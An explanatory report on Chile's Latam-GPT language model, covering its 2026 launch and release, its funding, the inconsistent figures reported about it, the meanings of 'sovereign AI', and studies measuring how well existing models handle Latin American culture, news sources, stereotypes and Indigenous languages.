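# Latam-GPT and the Latin American case for sovereign AI

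## What did Chile launch in February 2026?

Latam-GPT is a large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project that built it, which is also called Latam-GPT. On 10 February 2026, Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, presented the model in the studios of the public broadcaster TVN as a step towards technological sovereignty for the region. People outside the project could not download the model until its files went online at the end of May. The Latin American team made it by further training Llama 3.1, a model from the US company Meta, on a large body of mostly regional text.

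### The basic terms

A language model is a program that continues text. From the words so far it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, adds one, and starts again. Those pieces are tokens: words or parts of words. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, quote a rule of thumb from Alexandra García, who runs data and partnerships for Latam-GPT: one token of Spanish is about four characters. (CENIA publishes the index with the United Nations' economic commission for the region. Álvaro Soto is CENIA's director and Rodrigo Durán its executive director, so the chapter on Latam-GPT is largely the project's account of itself.)

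The program calculates each prediction using adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Latam-GPT has about 70 billion of them. Training means running the program over text and adjusting those numbers until its predictions improve. When someone asks for the capital of Peru, an example from Soto and colleagues, the program computes the answer "Lima" through billions of arithmetic operations on the question, rather than looking it up in a stored list of capitals.

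Most teams adapt a large model that someone else has already trained, called a base model, instead of training one from scratch. Latam-GPT's base model is Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The adapted model's full name is Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, a final round of training on example requests and answers that teaches the model to follow instructions.

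Meta publishes Llama's weights, and the Latam-GPT project has published its own model's weights. Anyone may download, run and alter a model with open weights under the terms of its licence, but the training text and code may still be private. Most news reports call Latam-GPT "open source", which suggests more than open weights. In the model card for *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0*, the notice released with the files, the LatamGPT Team (2026) promised the training corpus and a technical report "soon".

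### A model for developers

The Latam-GPT project has released model files, whereas ChatGPT, despite its similar name, is a finished service that OpenAI runs on its own computers and offers to the public through a website. At two bytes per parameter, Latam-GPT's weights alone fill about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, and the LatamGPT Team recommends using several high-end processors. The team also leaves filters, monitoring and rules of use to whoever builds a product on the model.

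Soto describes Latam-GPT as a "base engine" around which others can build whatever car they like. The news agency AFP, in *Latam-GPT* (2026), reported two proposed uses at the launch. The Chilean company Digevo planned customer-service programs for airlines and retailers that would handle local slang, and Soto suggested tools for hospitals with logistical problems. The model can hold a conversation once someone has it running, but the public has no official place to chat with it. The team ran a chat site, Copuchat, for six months, but according to Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, its purpose was to collect questions and answers from Latin American users for a test set. On 30 October 2026, the trade publication TeleSemana, in *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026), still described Latam-GPT as a foundation for later services, with no finished application for companies or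 users.

### From 2023 to the download

CENIA began the project in October 2023, according to Soto and colleagues. The news agency AP gives January 2023, but CENIA's own date is more trustworthy and fits better with AP's description of the work as a two-year effort. The team first had to find text, so it went "door to door" to universities, libraries and ministries. It hoped for 100 gigabytes and had over 900 in less than a year.

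The project became widely known in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. That week Valverde (2025), in *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power*, reported that the official launch would follow in June. The promised performance was comparable to that of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In April, the Mexican trade magazine Energy Magazine still gave the June date. The model did not launch in June, and CENIA then scheduled a preliminary version for the end of 2025.

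The launch ceremony on 10 February 2026 left it unclear when Latam-GPT would be released and on what terms. AP reported that the first version would come out later that month, but Latin America Reports, in *Latam GPT* (2026), gave the date as September. Two days after the ceremony, the consultancy Access Partnership, in *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model* (2026), still listed the licence and whether anyone could download the weights among the points to watch.

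Both dates turned out wrong. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, gives 29 May 2026 as the publication date in its listing for *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026). In *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), the language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo dates the release to 1 June, citing an announcement by Omar Florez, the Peruvian engineer who leads the project's pre-training team. Most likely, the team put the files on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, on the Friday and announced them on the Monday. Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page also shows a revision on 8 June.

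The model became available for download 108 days after the launch ceremony. The February coverage, including confident claims about how much better the model understands the region, therefore described something that no outsider had been able to run.

### Who takes part

Euronews, in *What is Latam-GPT* (2026), calls CENIA a private corporation with public funding, and the Buenos Aires Times says it is made up of several universities. Chile's science ministry has backed the project from the start and helped win support in other countries. So has CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, which lends to governments across the region.

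Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing arm of the US company Amazon, provided the servers for the first version. Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation, worked on cleaning and sorting the text. Its director, Rodrigo Roa, told Soto and colleagues that the foundation had processed more than a billion documents. The University of Tarapacá, in Chile's far north, is due to house a supercomputer for later versions.

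Most of the other participants gave text or advice. The earliest included the Council of Rectors of Chilean Universities, three Mexican research centres and the Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina. Datysoc, a Uruguayan group that works on technology and human rights, advises on copyright. *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, published by Brookings, cites court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia as examples of the partners' holdings. Soto acknowledged at the launch that many of the people involved are volunteers.

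### What it cost

The launch budget of about $550,000 came from CENIA and CAF. Marca Chile, the country's official promotion agency, names CAF as the main source of that money in *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), but Soto and colleagues name CENIA as the main funder of the project as a whole.

They also say, without itemising the figure, that the project "has mobilized an investment close to $3 million". That may include staff time and computing that partners contributed in kind, in which case both it and the $550,000 can be right. Florez puts the main training run at about $360,000, so $550,000 is believable as the direct cost of making the model but unlikely to cover all the work around it. Neither the $550,000 nor Florez's figure includes the Tarapacá supercomputer, at around $4.5 million.

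### Figures that do not agree

The figures reported for Latam-GPT vary from article to article, mostly because writers repeat old counts or attach a correct number to the wrong thing.

Latam-GPT has about 70 billion parameters, the same as its base model; Hugging Face lists 71 billion, a difference due to rounding. In February 2025 InfoQ (2025) reported 50 billion, which was the plan at the time, and the news digest *Microsoft's first MAI foundation models* gave the same figure later that year. Access Partnership printed "70000 parameters", presumably a mistranslation of the Spanish *70 mil millones*, literally "seventy thousand million". Latin America Reports wrote that the model was trained on "70 billion words", which appears to be the parameter count mislabelled as a word count.

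Institutions and countries are messier, because the project kept growing while journalists reused earlier press releases.

| Date of the count | Institutions | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | more than 30 | not given | Energy Magazine |
| 2025 | 33 | 20, as origins of text | *Microsoft's first MAI foundation models* |
| Second half of 2025 | more than 40, some of them individuals | 12, ten of them in Latin America | Soto and colleagues |
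| February 2026 | 65 formal alliances | 15, as participants | Soto at the launch |
| Release of the weights, 2026 | more than 75 | 20, as origins of data | LatamGPT Team |
| October 2026 | about 60 | 15, as participants | TeleSemana |

The Chilean outlet TVR reported Soto's launch-day count. The best figure for the number of institutions is the LatamGPT Team's "more than 75", because it comes from the project and was published with the finished model. TeleSemana gave a lower number later, in a report on an agreement with Microsoft, and probably took it from the launch material.

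Published counts of the people and institutions behind Latam-GPT differ. On launch day, Marca Chile credited the model to more than 30 institutions and 60 specialists, the same figures Energy Magazine had printed ten months earlier. Access Partnership reported more than 60 institutions and close to 200 specialists, so 60 refers to people in one count and organisations in the other. Soto said there were "more than 100" collaborators. The only obvious explanation for the gap between that figure and 200 is that "collaborator" can be defined broadly or narrowly.

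AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* gives the number of countries as eight, and IntelliNews repeats it in *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). AFP and Euronews both name the same eight (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), but as examples, so the total seems to come from a list that was never complete. The figure of fifteen is for countries with participants, some of which may lie outside the region, since InfoQ mentions supporting institutions in the United States and Spain. The figure of twenty is for places that the training data covers. The LatamGPT Team name all of them, and the only Caribbean ones are Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico, a US territory. Haiti, Jamaica and the other French- and English-speaking islands are not included.

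Accounts also differ on the amount of training text. The team collected eight terabytes of data from the web and from partners, but AFP reported that it trained Latam-GPT on more than eight terabytes. The main training stage used about 297 billion tokens, according to the LatamGPT Team, which other accounts round to 300 billion. By García's rule of four characters to a token, and at about one byte per character, that is some 1.2 terabytes, or roughly a seventh of the collection. García has also given 4.5 trillion tokens as the total available, which by the same rule would be nearer 18 terabytes, so that total and the eight terabytes cannot refer to the same body of text. Araujo's figure of roughly 230 billion words is compatible with the 297 billion tokens, because many words take more than one token.

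## What did Boric mean by "at the table, not on the menu"?

Boric meant that Latin America should help make AI, not only buy it. He ended the launch speech on 10 February 2026 with the line. La Nación's *Chile*, a report from the news agency ANSA, gives the Spanish as "Estamos en la mesa, no somos el menú", literally "We are at the table, we are not the menu". The AFP version in Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) has "we're not on the menu", the usual English wording.

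### The launch speech

The ceremony opened with a reading of "El grito" ("The Cry"), in which the Chilean poet Gabriela Mistral calls for Latin American unity. Boric took up the same theme in his speech. He called the Puerto Rican singer Bad Bunny's Super Bowl performance two days earlier "a geopolitical act". The US president had been promoting an updated Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century policy that Boric summed up as "America for the Americans". Boric said Bad Bunny had answered that everyone who lives on the continent is American. The Chilean artist Alfredo Jaar had made the same point decades before by projecting a map of the United States in Times Square with the words "This is not America".

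Boric then argued that cultural statements like these need language, and that AI now determines language whether people like it or not, so the region should treat AI as an opportunity. That exaggerates AI's effect on language, but it explains why he talked about Bad Bunny at the launch of a language model. AP quotes a plainer version, in which Boric called it "strategic and urgent" for Latin America and the Caribbean to play a role in AI.

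*LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) quotes Boric as saying that some might think a Latin American language generator was a matter for nerds, but "here we're defending our identity and our right to exist". He seems to mean the right to a place in the record that people increasingly consult through AI. A comparison that IntelliNews reports from the same event makes his claim more plausible, since far more information is available about European historical events than about Latin American milestones. Chile's science minister, Aldo Valle, similarly warned that the region could lose a significant part of its traditions if it were only a "passive user or recipient" of AI.

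### Where the saying comes from

The earliest known example of the saying is a 1993 headline in the magazine *Middle East Insight*, "Lebanon— At the Table or on the Menu?", over a commentary on a possible accord between Syria and Israel. *The Dictionary of Modern Proverbs* cites the headline in an entry that Garson O'Toole (2013) relayed in *MIT Sloan Sports Analytics Conference Quotes*, a post to a mailing list on American English. Lebanon was a small country whose neighbours might settle its future without it, so the meaning was already close to Boric's. By 2002 an education activist in Utah was calling the saying an adage. Barry Popik, who collects the histories of American phrases, lists it as a Washington political saying of unknown origin, and one of his examples, from the trade paper *Automotive News* in 2004, is about life on Capitol Hill.

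Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, used the saying at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Zhao reports in *Amid US-China rivalry, Washington takes aim* that he was asked whether tensions with China were making it harder for the United States to keep its alliances. Blinken replied with the saying and added that Washington had "re-engaged multilaterally". The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called this the "law of the jungle", according to Chinascope's *People's Daily on Blinken's "Table and Menu" Statement*.

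Boric's most likely immediate source is Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada. On 20 January 2026, three weeks before the Chilean launch, Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, told the World Economic Forum that middle powers needed to join forces: "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, praised the speech at a press conference the next day, according to the National Post's *Carney's Davos speech was 'very good,' Sheinbaum says* (2026). On AI, Carney said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies.

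All of this evidence is circumstantial. In ANSA's report, Boric credits Bad Bunny and Jaar but not Carney, and any politician could have picked up such a common saying elsewhere.

Carney used the phrase as a warning, while Boric used it to announce that the region had already sat down at the table. Carney went on to say that a country that negotiates alone with a great power and accepts what it is offered has only "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". That standard is uncomfortable for Latam-GPT, which began as a Meta model and was trained on Amazon's servers.

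### Four claims in one word

The people behind Latam-GPT use "sovereignty" and the language around it for at least four different things. Each needs its own evidence.

They talk most about representation, arguing that AI models should describe the region knowledgeably and fairly. Valle said the project set out to combat prejudices and generalisations about Latin Americans, and the Buenos Aires Times reports that it aims to end depictions in which Latin America always looks the same. Soto accepts that foreign models contain Latin American data but says the proportion is small. In a *Wired* interview that Rivero quotes, Soto imagined using a foreign model to modernise the region's schools. He said that if the model were asked for an example, "it will probably talk about George Washington". Durán's version of the argument, which Bove reports in *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), is that AI models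 make more mistakes when they answer questions about Latin America.

Supporters often back this claim by citing how little training data is in Spanish or Portuguese. Latin America Reports puts the shares at about 4 per cent for Spanish and 2 per cent for Portuguese. These percentages are weak evidence, because they include text from Spain and Portugal, and because a small share of a huge collection can still be a lot of text. For example, 4 per cent of ten trillion tokens is 400 billion, more than the 297 billion in Latam-GPT's main training stage. It would be better evidence if foreign models did badly, and Latam-GPT did better, on a large set of questions written by people from the region. Florez's team collected questions through Copuchat for this kind of test.

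Boric and Soto also argue that the region should have people who can train models. Boric said the project would give more Latin Americans an understanding of how AI works, increase scientific specialisation and create new research networks. Soto told *Wired* that the region's academics have few chances to work deeply with large models, and compared this to studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. According to TVR, Marcelo Faccina, who works on digital development at CAF, said at the launch that the project's objective was to develop Latin America's own capabilities.

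Some evidence suggests that the region's expertise is growing. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of the 20 countries in CENIA's latest AI index have at least one specialised AI research centre, seven percentage points more than in the previous edition. All 20 have master's programmes in the field and 14 have doctorates. Much of this would probably have happened without Latam-GPT, though, and a master's programme does not show that anyone can manage a training run for a model of Latam-GPT's size. The evidence would be stronger if the team behind version 1.0 trained a second model and its members stayed in the region. Brookings warns that most countries lose their best AI researchers to better-paid jobs in richer ones. Rivero credits the project with giving hundreds of technologists and data scientists practical training, but does not say what they did next.

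Most people probably take "technological sovereignty" to mean autonomy, so that no supplier can cut off, reprice or change a service the region needs. Faccina came close to this at the launch by speaking of leaving technological dependence behind. IntelliNews mentions a related concern, that governments have less control over policy when they use foreign models at national scale. Soto makes a milder point, that Latin Americans "cannot sit around waiting" for foreign companies to ask what they need. That complaint is about the companies' priorities, and it would still apply if they promised never to raise a price or withdraw a product.

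Governments have reasons to worry about being cut off. Julia Pomares (2026), in a presentation for Spain's Fundación Carolina, points to the critical role of Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX, in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Pomares also lists a June 2026 directive in which President Trump granted some customers priority access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which means others have to wait.

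A region could test its autonomy by supposing, for each foreign supplier in turn, that the supplier refused all further business, then working out which services would stop and how long it would take to replace them. South American governments have tried to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers before. In 2009 the regional bloc UNASUR announced a fibre-optic network that would send less of the continent's internet traffic through the United States. Rivero recalls that it never materialised because of political disagreements, lack of money and UNASUR's eventual collapse.

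The last claim is that the region should earn from AI as well as pay for it. This is implicit in Boric's description of Latin America as "an active and sovereign player in the economy of the future", which appears in Marca Chile's official account of the launch. ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, shows why the idea appeals. Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14 per cent of the world's visits to AI tools but attract only 1.12 per cent of AI investment.

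Neither figure measures how much money leaves the region. Judging the claim would require data on what local companies earn from products built on Latam-GPT, and on whether payments to foreign AI and cloud companies fall as a result. Boric also stressed that users of the model pay no licence fees. That saves them money, but it creates income only if a company such as Digevo sells a service built on the model.

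### Definitions of sovereign AI

Brookings defines sovereign AI as a country's or region's ability to control the AI systems it uses, in keeping with its strategic interests, laws and ethics, cultural priorities and security needs. This definition covers autonomy under "control" and representation under "cultural priorities". Capability is at most a means to these ends, since a government could in principle meet the definition by hiring foreign engineers under a strict contract. Economic share fits only under "strategic interests", a term that can include almost anything.

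Carney was speaking about states in general when he described sovereignty as increasingly anchored in "the ability to withstand pressure". Applied to AI, that description covers only autonomy, because a country could withstand great pressure with a model trained on nothing about its poets.

A more practical definition is that AI is sovereign to the extent that a country or region can build, run, change and govern it without a foreign supplier's consent. This covers capability as well as autonomy, because building and changing a model require people who know how. The definition suits Latam-GPT better than a yes-or-no test because the answer can differ for the training text, the weights and the computers. It treats representation and earnings as goals a country may pursue with sovereign AI, not as forms of sovereignty. That makes the project's case odd, since representation is the claim its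 leaders make most often.

### How the claims come apart

If a US company licensed newspaper archives from Lima and Bogotá and paid local teachers to write test questions, it might produce a model that answered questions about Peru and Colombia more accurately than any local system. Latin America would then be represented, but the company could still double the price the following month. Rivero thinks large companies could make such adaptations cheaply, leaving Latam-GPT with only a brief advantage.

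Latam-GPT's training text is mostly regional, but the model runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. TeleSemana reports that Microsoft is contributing $250,000 in Azure credits until February 2027. Manuel Reyes, who teaches engineering at Universidad Andrés Bello in Chile, objects in the newspaper La Tercera that the model still depends on outside infrastructure, even if it works in the region's language and solves local problems.

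Having people who can train a model does not guarantee autonomy either. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had plenty of them, but in 2025, by Pomares's account, it tried to use Chinese chips and ended up turning to Nvidia, a US company, for the training phase.

### Does the slogan promise too much?

Alejandro Barros, a professor of industrial engineering at the University of Chile, told AFP that with such a tiny budget, Latam-GPT has "no chance" of competing against the major models. Rivero describes a wider "sovereignty paradox", in which the word "sovereignty" works well in politics, but companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have resources several orders of magnitude larger than Latin American countries could raise together.

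CENIA replies that it is not trying to compete, as Durán told Bove in July 2026. Open Source For You's *Chile Launches Open Source Latam-GPT To Power Latin America's AI Sovereignty* (2026) described the model at its launch as shared regional infrastructure rather than a consumer chatbot. Soto calls it a "technological public good". Asked by *Wired* what success would look like in 2030, Soto hoped that organisations would have applied the technology in fields such as education, and that young Latin Americans would be better prepared because they had tools that covered their history and culture. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that even meaningful coverage of the region's full diversity would probably take "at least a decade".

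This is a good answer to Barros, since a model can be useful without beating ChatGPT. It is a weaker defence of the slogan, because if Latin Americans keep using ChatGPT and Gemini for most purposes, they remain as exposed to those suppliers as before. The aims Soto and Durán describe in detail are mostly representation and capability, while Boric and Faccina made the larger promises about dependence and the economy of the future at the launch. Rivero suggests judging the project against a Latin America that only consumes AI made elsewhere. By that measure, training a few hundred specialists might justify $550,000 even if few people ever used the model.

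## Do existing AI models know Latin America less well?

Existing models do know Latin America less well, but the size of the gap depends on the user. In the largest test so far, models scored 2 to 10 percentage points lower on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America than on questions about Spain. The leading models of 2024 barely worked for people who write in Quechua or Náhuatl.

Boric illustrated the imbalance in historical information by comparing the siege of Calais with the siege of Chillán, from Chile's war of independence (Euronews, 2026). His complaint was about what people have written and put online. It doesn't establish whether AI models give worse answers as a result, which several groups of researchers have tested.

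### Where the 4 per cent comes from

TeleSemana attributes to Latam-GPT's promoters the often-repeated claim that Spanish makes up 4 per cent of training data and Portuguese 2 per cent, but gives no further source. A lower figure of 2 to 3 per cent for the two languages combined also circulates and seems no better sourced.

The 4 per cent may come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives the archive away. *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages* (Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, puts Spanish at 4.62 per cent of that archive. Common Crawl describes its data as one of the most widely used sources for training language models, and admits that the data has always been biased towards English. If the figure does come from there, the share of Spanish in a finished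 model's training data could be higher or lower, because AI companies filter the archive and add other text.

Spanish is also less neglected than the figure suggests. English accounts for 49.5 per cent of websites and Spanish for 6.0 per cent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). But *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of just over 600 million Spanish speakers, about 7 per cent of the world's population, so Spanish's share of the web is only a little below its share of people. Quechua is far more underrepresented. Its 7 million speakers are nearly 0.1 per cent of humanity, but its share of Common Crawl is less than a hundredth of that, at 0.0006 per cent, according to Lucas and colleagues.

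### LatamQA

Shares of training data are only indirect evidence of what models know, so it is better to ask the models questions. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) does this with a multiple-choice test called LatamQA. Most of the team work at the French research institute Inria or at Chilean universities, and two list CENIA as an affiliation.

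The team started from Wikipedia's category pages on the culture of 20 countries, such as "Cultura de Chile", and used a program to follow the subcategories up to five levels down. A sociologist removed subcategories that had little to do with a particular country, which left 154,000 articles. The team then labelled 500 articles by hand for cultural relevance and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. About 26,000 articles remained.

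A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote multiple-choice questions from these articles, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. One question asks on which day of the month people in Argentina and Uruguay traditionally eat *ñoquis* (the 29th). Another asks which Mexican state the *memela*, a traditional dish, comes from (Puebla).

Two experts scored 100 of the questions for cultural relevance and rejected two. The team also compared 100 answers with the source articles and found nothing invented, although a sample of that size could miss an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent. The total number of questions is unclear, because Karmim and colleagues give over 26,000 in their abstract and 23,499 in the main text.

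The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first number in each pair is for questions in Portuguese or Spanish, and the second is for the same questions machine-translated into English.

| Model | Spanish-speaking Latin America | Spain | Spain's lead, in Spanish | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.2 / 64.5 | 76.0 / 80.5 | 6.8 | 65.9 / 66.2 |
| Mistral-small | 78.5 / 76.1 | 84.3 / 81.4 | 5.8 | 77.0 / 74.3 |
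| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 / 67.5 | 79.1 / 78.2 | 10.3 | 65.1 / 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5 / 78.2 | 88.0 / 85.1 | 6.5 | 80.0 / 76.1 |
| Mistral-medium | 83.9 / 80.5 | 87.1 / 85.4 | 3.2 | 82.6 / 81.8 |
| Qwen3-430B | 75.8 / 74.0 | 83.7 / 82.4 | 7.9 | 70.8 / 71.4 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 71.6 / 70.9 | 81.0 / 76.1 | 9.4 | 69.6 / 70.5 |
| Mistral-large | 85.4 / 81.8 | 87.6 / 86.4 | 2.2 | 84.3 / 83.0 |
| PatagonIA | 82.0 / 79.2 | 86.9 / 84.9 | 4.9 | 81.5 / 76.8 |

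Every model did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America. The difference is small for Mistral-large, from the French company Mistral. Kimi-K2-thinking, a Chinese model, got 28% of the Latin American questions wrong, compared with 19% of those about Spain. But the choice of model matters more than this gap. On Latin American questions, Mistral-large scored almost 14 points higher than Kimi, while Kimi's own gap between the two regions was about 9 points.

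The gap is only suggestive, because the two sets of questions are different. Wikipedia has so many articles on Spanish culture that the program went down only three levels of subcategories instead of five, so the questions about Spain probably cover better-known subjects. More of them are also about food and drink. Karmim and colleagues report no scores for people, so it is impossible to tell whether Spaniards would also find their questions easier than Latin Americans find theirs. They do cite an earlier, hand-written test, BLEnD, on which models also did better on Spain than on Mexico. Some of the gap is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

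LatamQA could also make models look better informed than they are. Every answer is in Wikipedia, which AI companies commonly use for training, so the test misses local knowledge that nobody has written an article about. The regional average depends heavily on large countries. Brazil contributes over 6,000 articles in Portuguese and Mexico almost 4,900, but Honduras only 180. Mistral-large's accuracy in Portuguese fell to between 75 and 80 per cent on dialect and on fictional characters, though the test has few questions on either. Latam-GPT's supporters expect a regional model to help with dialect, for example in customer service that handles slang.

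All nine models did better on the Latin American questions in Spanish than in English, so writing in Spanish is not in itself a handicap. Karmim and colleagues say the same of Portuguese, but in their results Llama, Qwen3 and Kimi did slightly better on questions about Brazil in English.

Specialised training gave PatagonIA, a model for Chilean Spanish, no clear advantage. It scored half a point higher than GPT-4.1-mini on Spanish-speaking Latin America and lower than Mistral-medium. The March 2026 version of the paper had no results for Latam-GPT, only a note that they would come "soon", and no update seems to have followed.

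### Which news sources models use

When someone asks a chatbot about last week's protest, the answer depends less on what the model learned in training than on which websites it finds. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned 1,901 events into questions, drawing on a month of news from April and May 2025 in nine countries from Brazil to Haiti. They sent 49,207 requests to three search engines and four language models with web search, varying the user's location and language to imitate locals, tourists, emigrants in the United States and American users writing in English.

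For local users, only 41.3 per cent of the news outlets that the search engines returned came from their own country. All four language models returned a smaller share, with shortfalls ranging from 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 11.6 for Perplexity Sonar. Compared with Google alone, GPT-4o-mini's shortfall was not statistically significant. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets made up more than half the total on every system.

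Kerche and colleagues also measured how often each system relies on the same outlets. A system has an "effective number" of 100 outlets if two outlets, each picked at random from a different random response, have a 1 in 100 chance of matching. This is the score it would get if it drew evenly on 100 outlets. For questions in local languages, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity Sonar drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines, but Grok 3 drew on more. Search engines also serve users unequally. Across all nine countries, Google showed locals an effective 76.5 outlets, compared with 124 for English-speaking users in the United States.

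Kerche and colleagues compared sources but did not check whether the answers were worse. A foreign newspaper may be the better source in a country where the government controls the press. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they could see only the sources that GPT-4o-mini cited but counted everything the other models retrieved.

Training a model on more regional text would not close this gap by itself, because the list of websites comes from the search system attached to the model. A developer who wanted more Peruvian newspapers in the answers could change how that system selects results, which would be much cheaper than training a 70-billion-parameter model.

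### Stereotypes in Spanish

Valle said that Latam-GPT set out to combat prejudices about Latin Americans. *SESGO* (Spanish for "bias"), by Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), instead tests for prejudices that Latin Americans hold about one another. Its 4,156 Spanish prompts cover race, gender, class and migrants. The researchers adapted 1,642 from an American test and built the rest around local sayings and hostile claims from social media. One saying is "Indio comido, indio ido", roughly "once the Indian has eaten, the Indian is gone".

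Each prompt describes two people and asks, for example, which of them was lazy. In the ambiguous version the text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is that there is not enough information. Robles and colleagues then calculate a bias score:

score = ± √((1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)²)

T is the share of responses that are wrong and harm the stereotyped group, and O is the share that are wrong and harm the other group. A perfect model scores 0. A positive score means the errors mostly harm the stereotyped group.

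On the ambiguous prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.110, GPT-4o mini 0.196 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.241. A small DeepSeek model scored −0.101, so its few errors leaned the other way. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 did far worse, at 0.694. On prompts that contained the answer, Llama scored −0.143. These figures follow the paper's text, because the captions on its two sets of results appear to be swapped.

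Prompts about migrants produced the most bias. GPT-4o mini scored 0.050 on race but 0.514 on migrants, where Llama 3.1 scored 0.993. The gap between T and O can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so to score 0.993 Llama must have picked one of the two people, without grounds, at least 70 per cent of the time. Robles and colleagues suggest that companies have trained their models to avoid American stereotypes, which do not cover Venezuelans in Colombia or Peru. That is plausible, but none of the migrant prompts came from the American test, so there were no English originals to compare them with.

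More regional text could make this problem worse, because the sayings are Latin American and the region's newspapers, novels and court records will contain them too. Latam-GPT is also built on the Llama 3.1 family that did badly here, though on a much larger version.

The evidence about tone is weaker. In *Advancing Equitable AI*, Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025) asked 12 Latin Americans and six models 54 questions on subjects such as corruption and colonisation. The people's answers were strongly negative, while ChatGPT's were strongly positive. The participants were recruited online, and 12 people are too few to represent the region.

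### Indigenous languages

The gap is by far the largest for people who use Indigenous languages. In their study for the development bank, Lucas and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Phi-3 in Quechua, Guaraní, Aymara, Náhuatl, Mapuche, K'iche' and Tupi-Guaraní. Interpreters of the first five languages helped with the evaluation. Microsoft, which makes Phi-3, sponsored the study.

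Each model had to write an article and an email, and to summarise and discuss a text, once from a brief instruction and once from a detailed one. The team scored expression, understanding and cultural fit from 0 to 10, with Spanish fixed at 10 for reference. They tested Catalan and Basque the same way for comparison. Their overall scores leave out Mapuche and Tupi-Guaraní.

| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia entries | Average score | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
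|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 10.0 million | 764,000 | 8.58 | 9.56 | 7.11 |
| Basque | 0.75 million | 448,000 | 6.92 | 8.66 | 4.32 |
| Quechua | 7.0 million | 24,000 | 3.72 | 4.35 | 2.78 |
| Náhuatl | 1.8 million | 4,000 | 3.42 | 4.89 | 1.22 |
| Guaraní | 6.5 million | 5,000 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 1.89 |
| Aymara | 1.9 million | 5,000 | 2.53 | 3.05 | 1.75 |
| K'iche' | 1.1 million | no figure | 1.25 | 1.85 | 0.35 |

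Only 54 per cent of the responses to questions in Indigenous languages appeared correct. Another 35 per cent were in a different language from the question, and 11 per cent mixed languages or repeated the same words over and over.

The amount of written text seems to matter much more than the number of speakers. Quechua has over nine times as many speakers as Basque, but Basque has 19 times as many Wikipedia entries and nearly twice the score. This makes the training-data argument much more convincing for Quechua than for Spanish.

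The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the team machine-translated the instructions into each language, and a model may sometimes have failed because the question was garbled. The ratings for cultural fit are especially doubtful, since K'iche' has the highest of the five Indigenous languages, 2.90, even though the models scored only 0.42 for expressing themselves in it. Still, no reasonable correction would bring the scores for these languages close to those for Spanish.

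Latam-GPT's first version does little for these users. Euronews reported at the launch that its content was mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and that the aim was to add Indigenous languages later. It is also built on a successor to one of the open-weight models that did badly in the test.

### Is the gap shrinking?

For Spanish and Portuguese it probably is, but the evidence is thin because the tested models are old. The development bank's results are for models from 2024. Kerche and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also date from 2024, as do several of the models in SESGO. Kimi-K2-thinking, one of the newest in LatamQA, came out in November 2025. None of these studies includes a leading model from 2026. Araujo's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* reports more recent tests, including one on CHOCLO, the project's own set of cultural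 questions, but they were designed to find out what Latam-GPT had gained.

The best sign of progress is that Spain's lead shrinks as Mistral's models get larger, from 5.8 points for the small model to 3.2 for the medium one and 2.2 for the large one. The lead should keep falling if newer models keep getting more capable. Size alone does not guarantee this, since Qwen3 and Kimi are also large and still have gaps of about 8 and 9 points.

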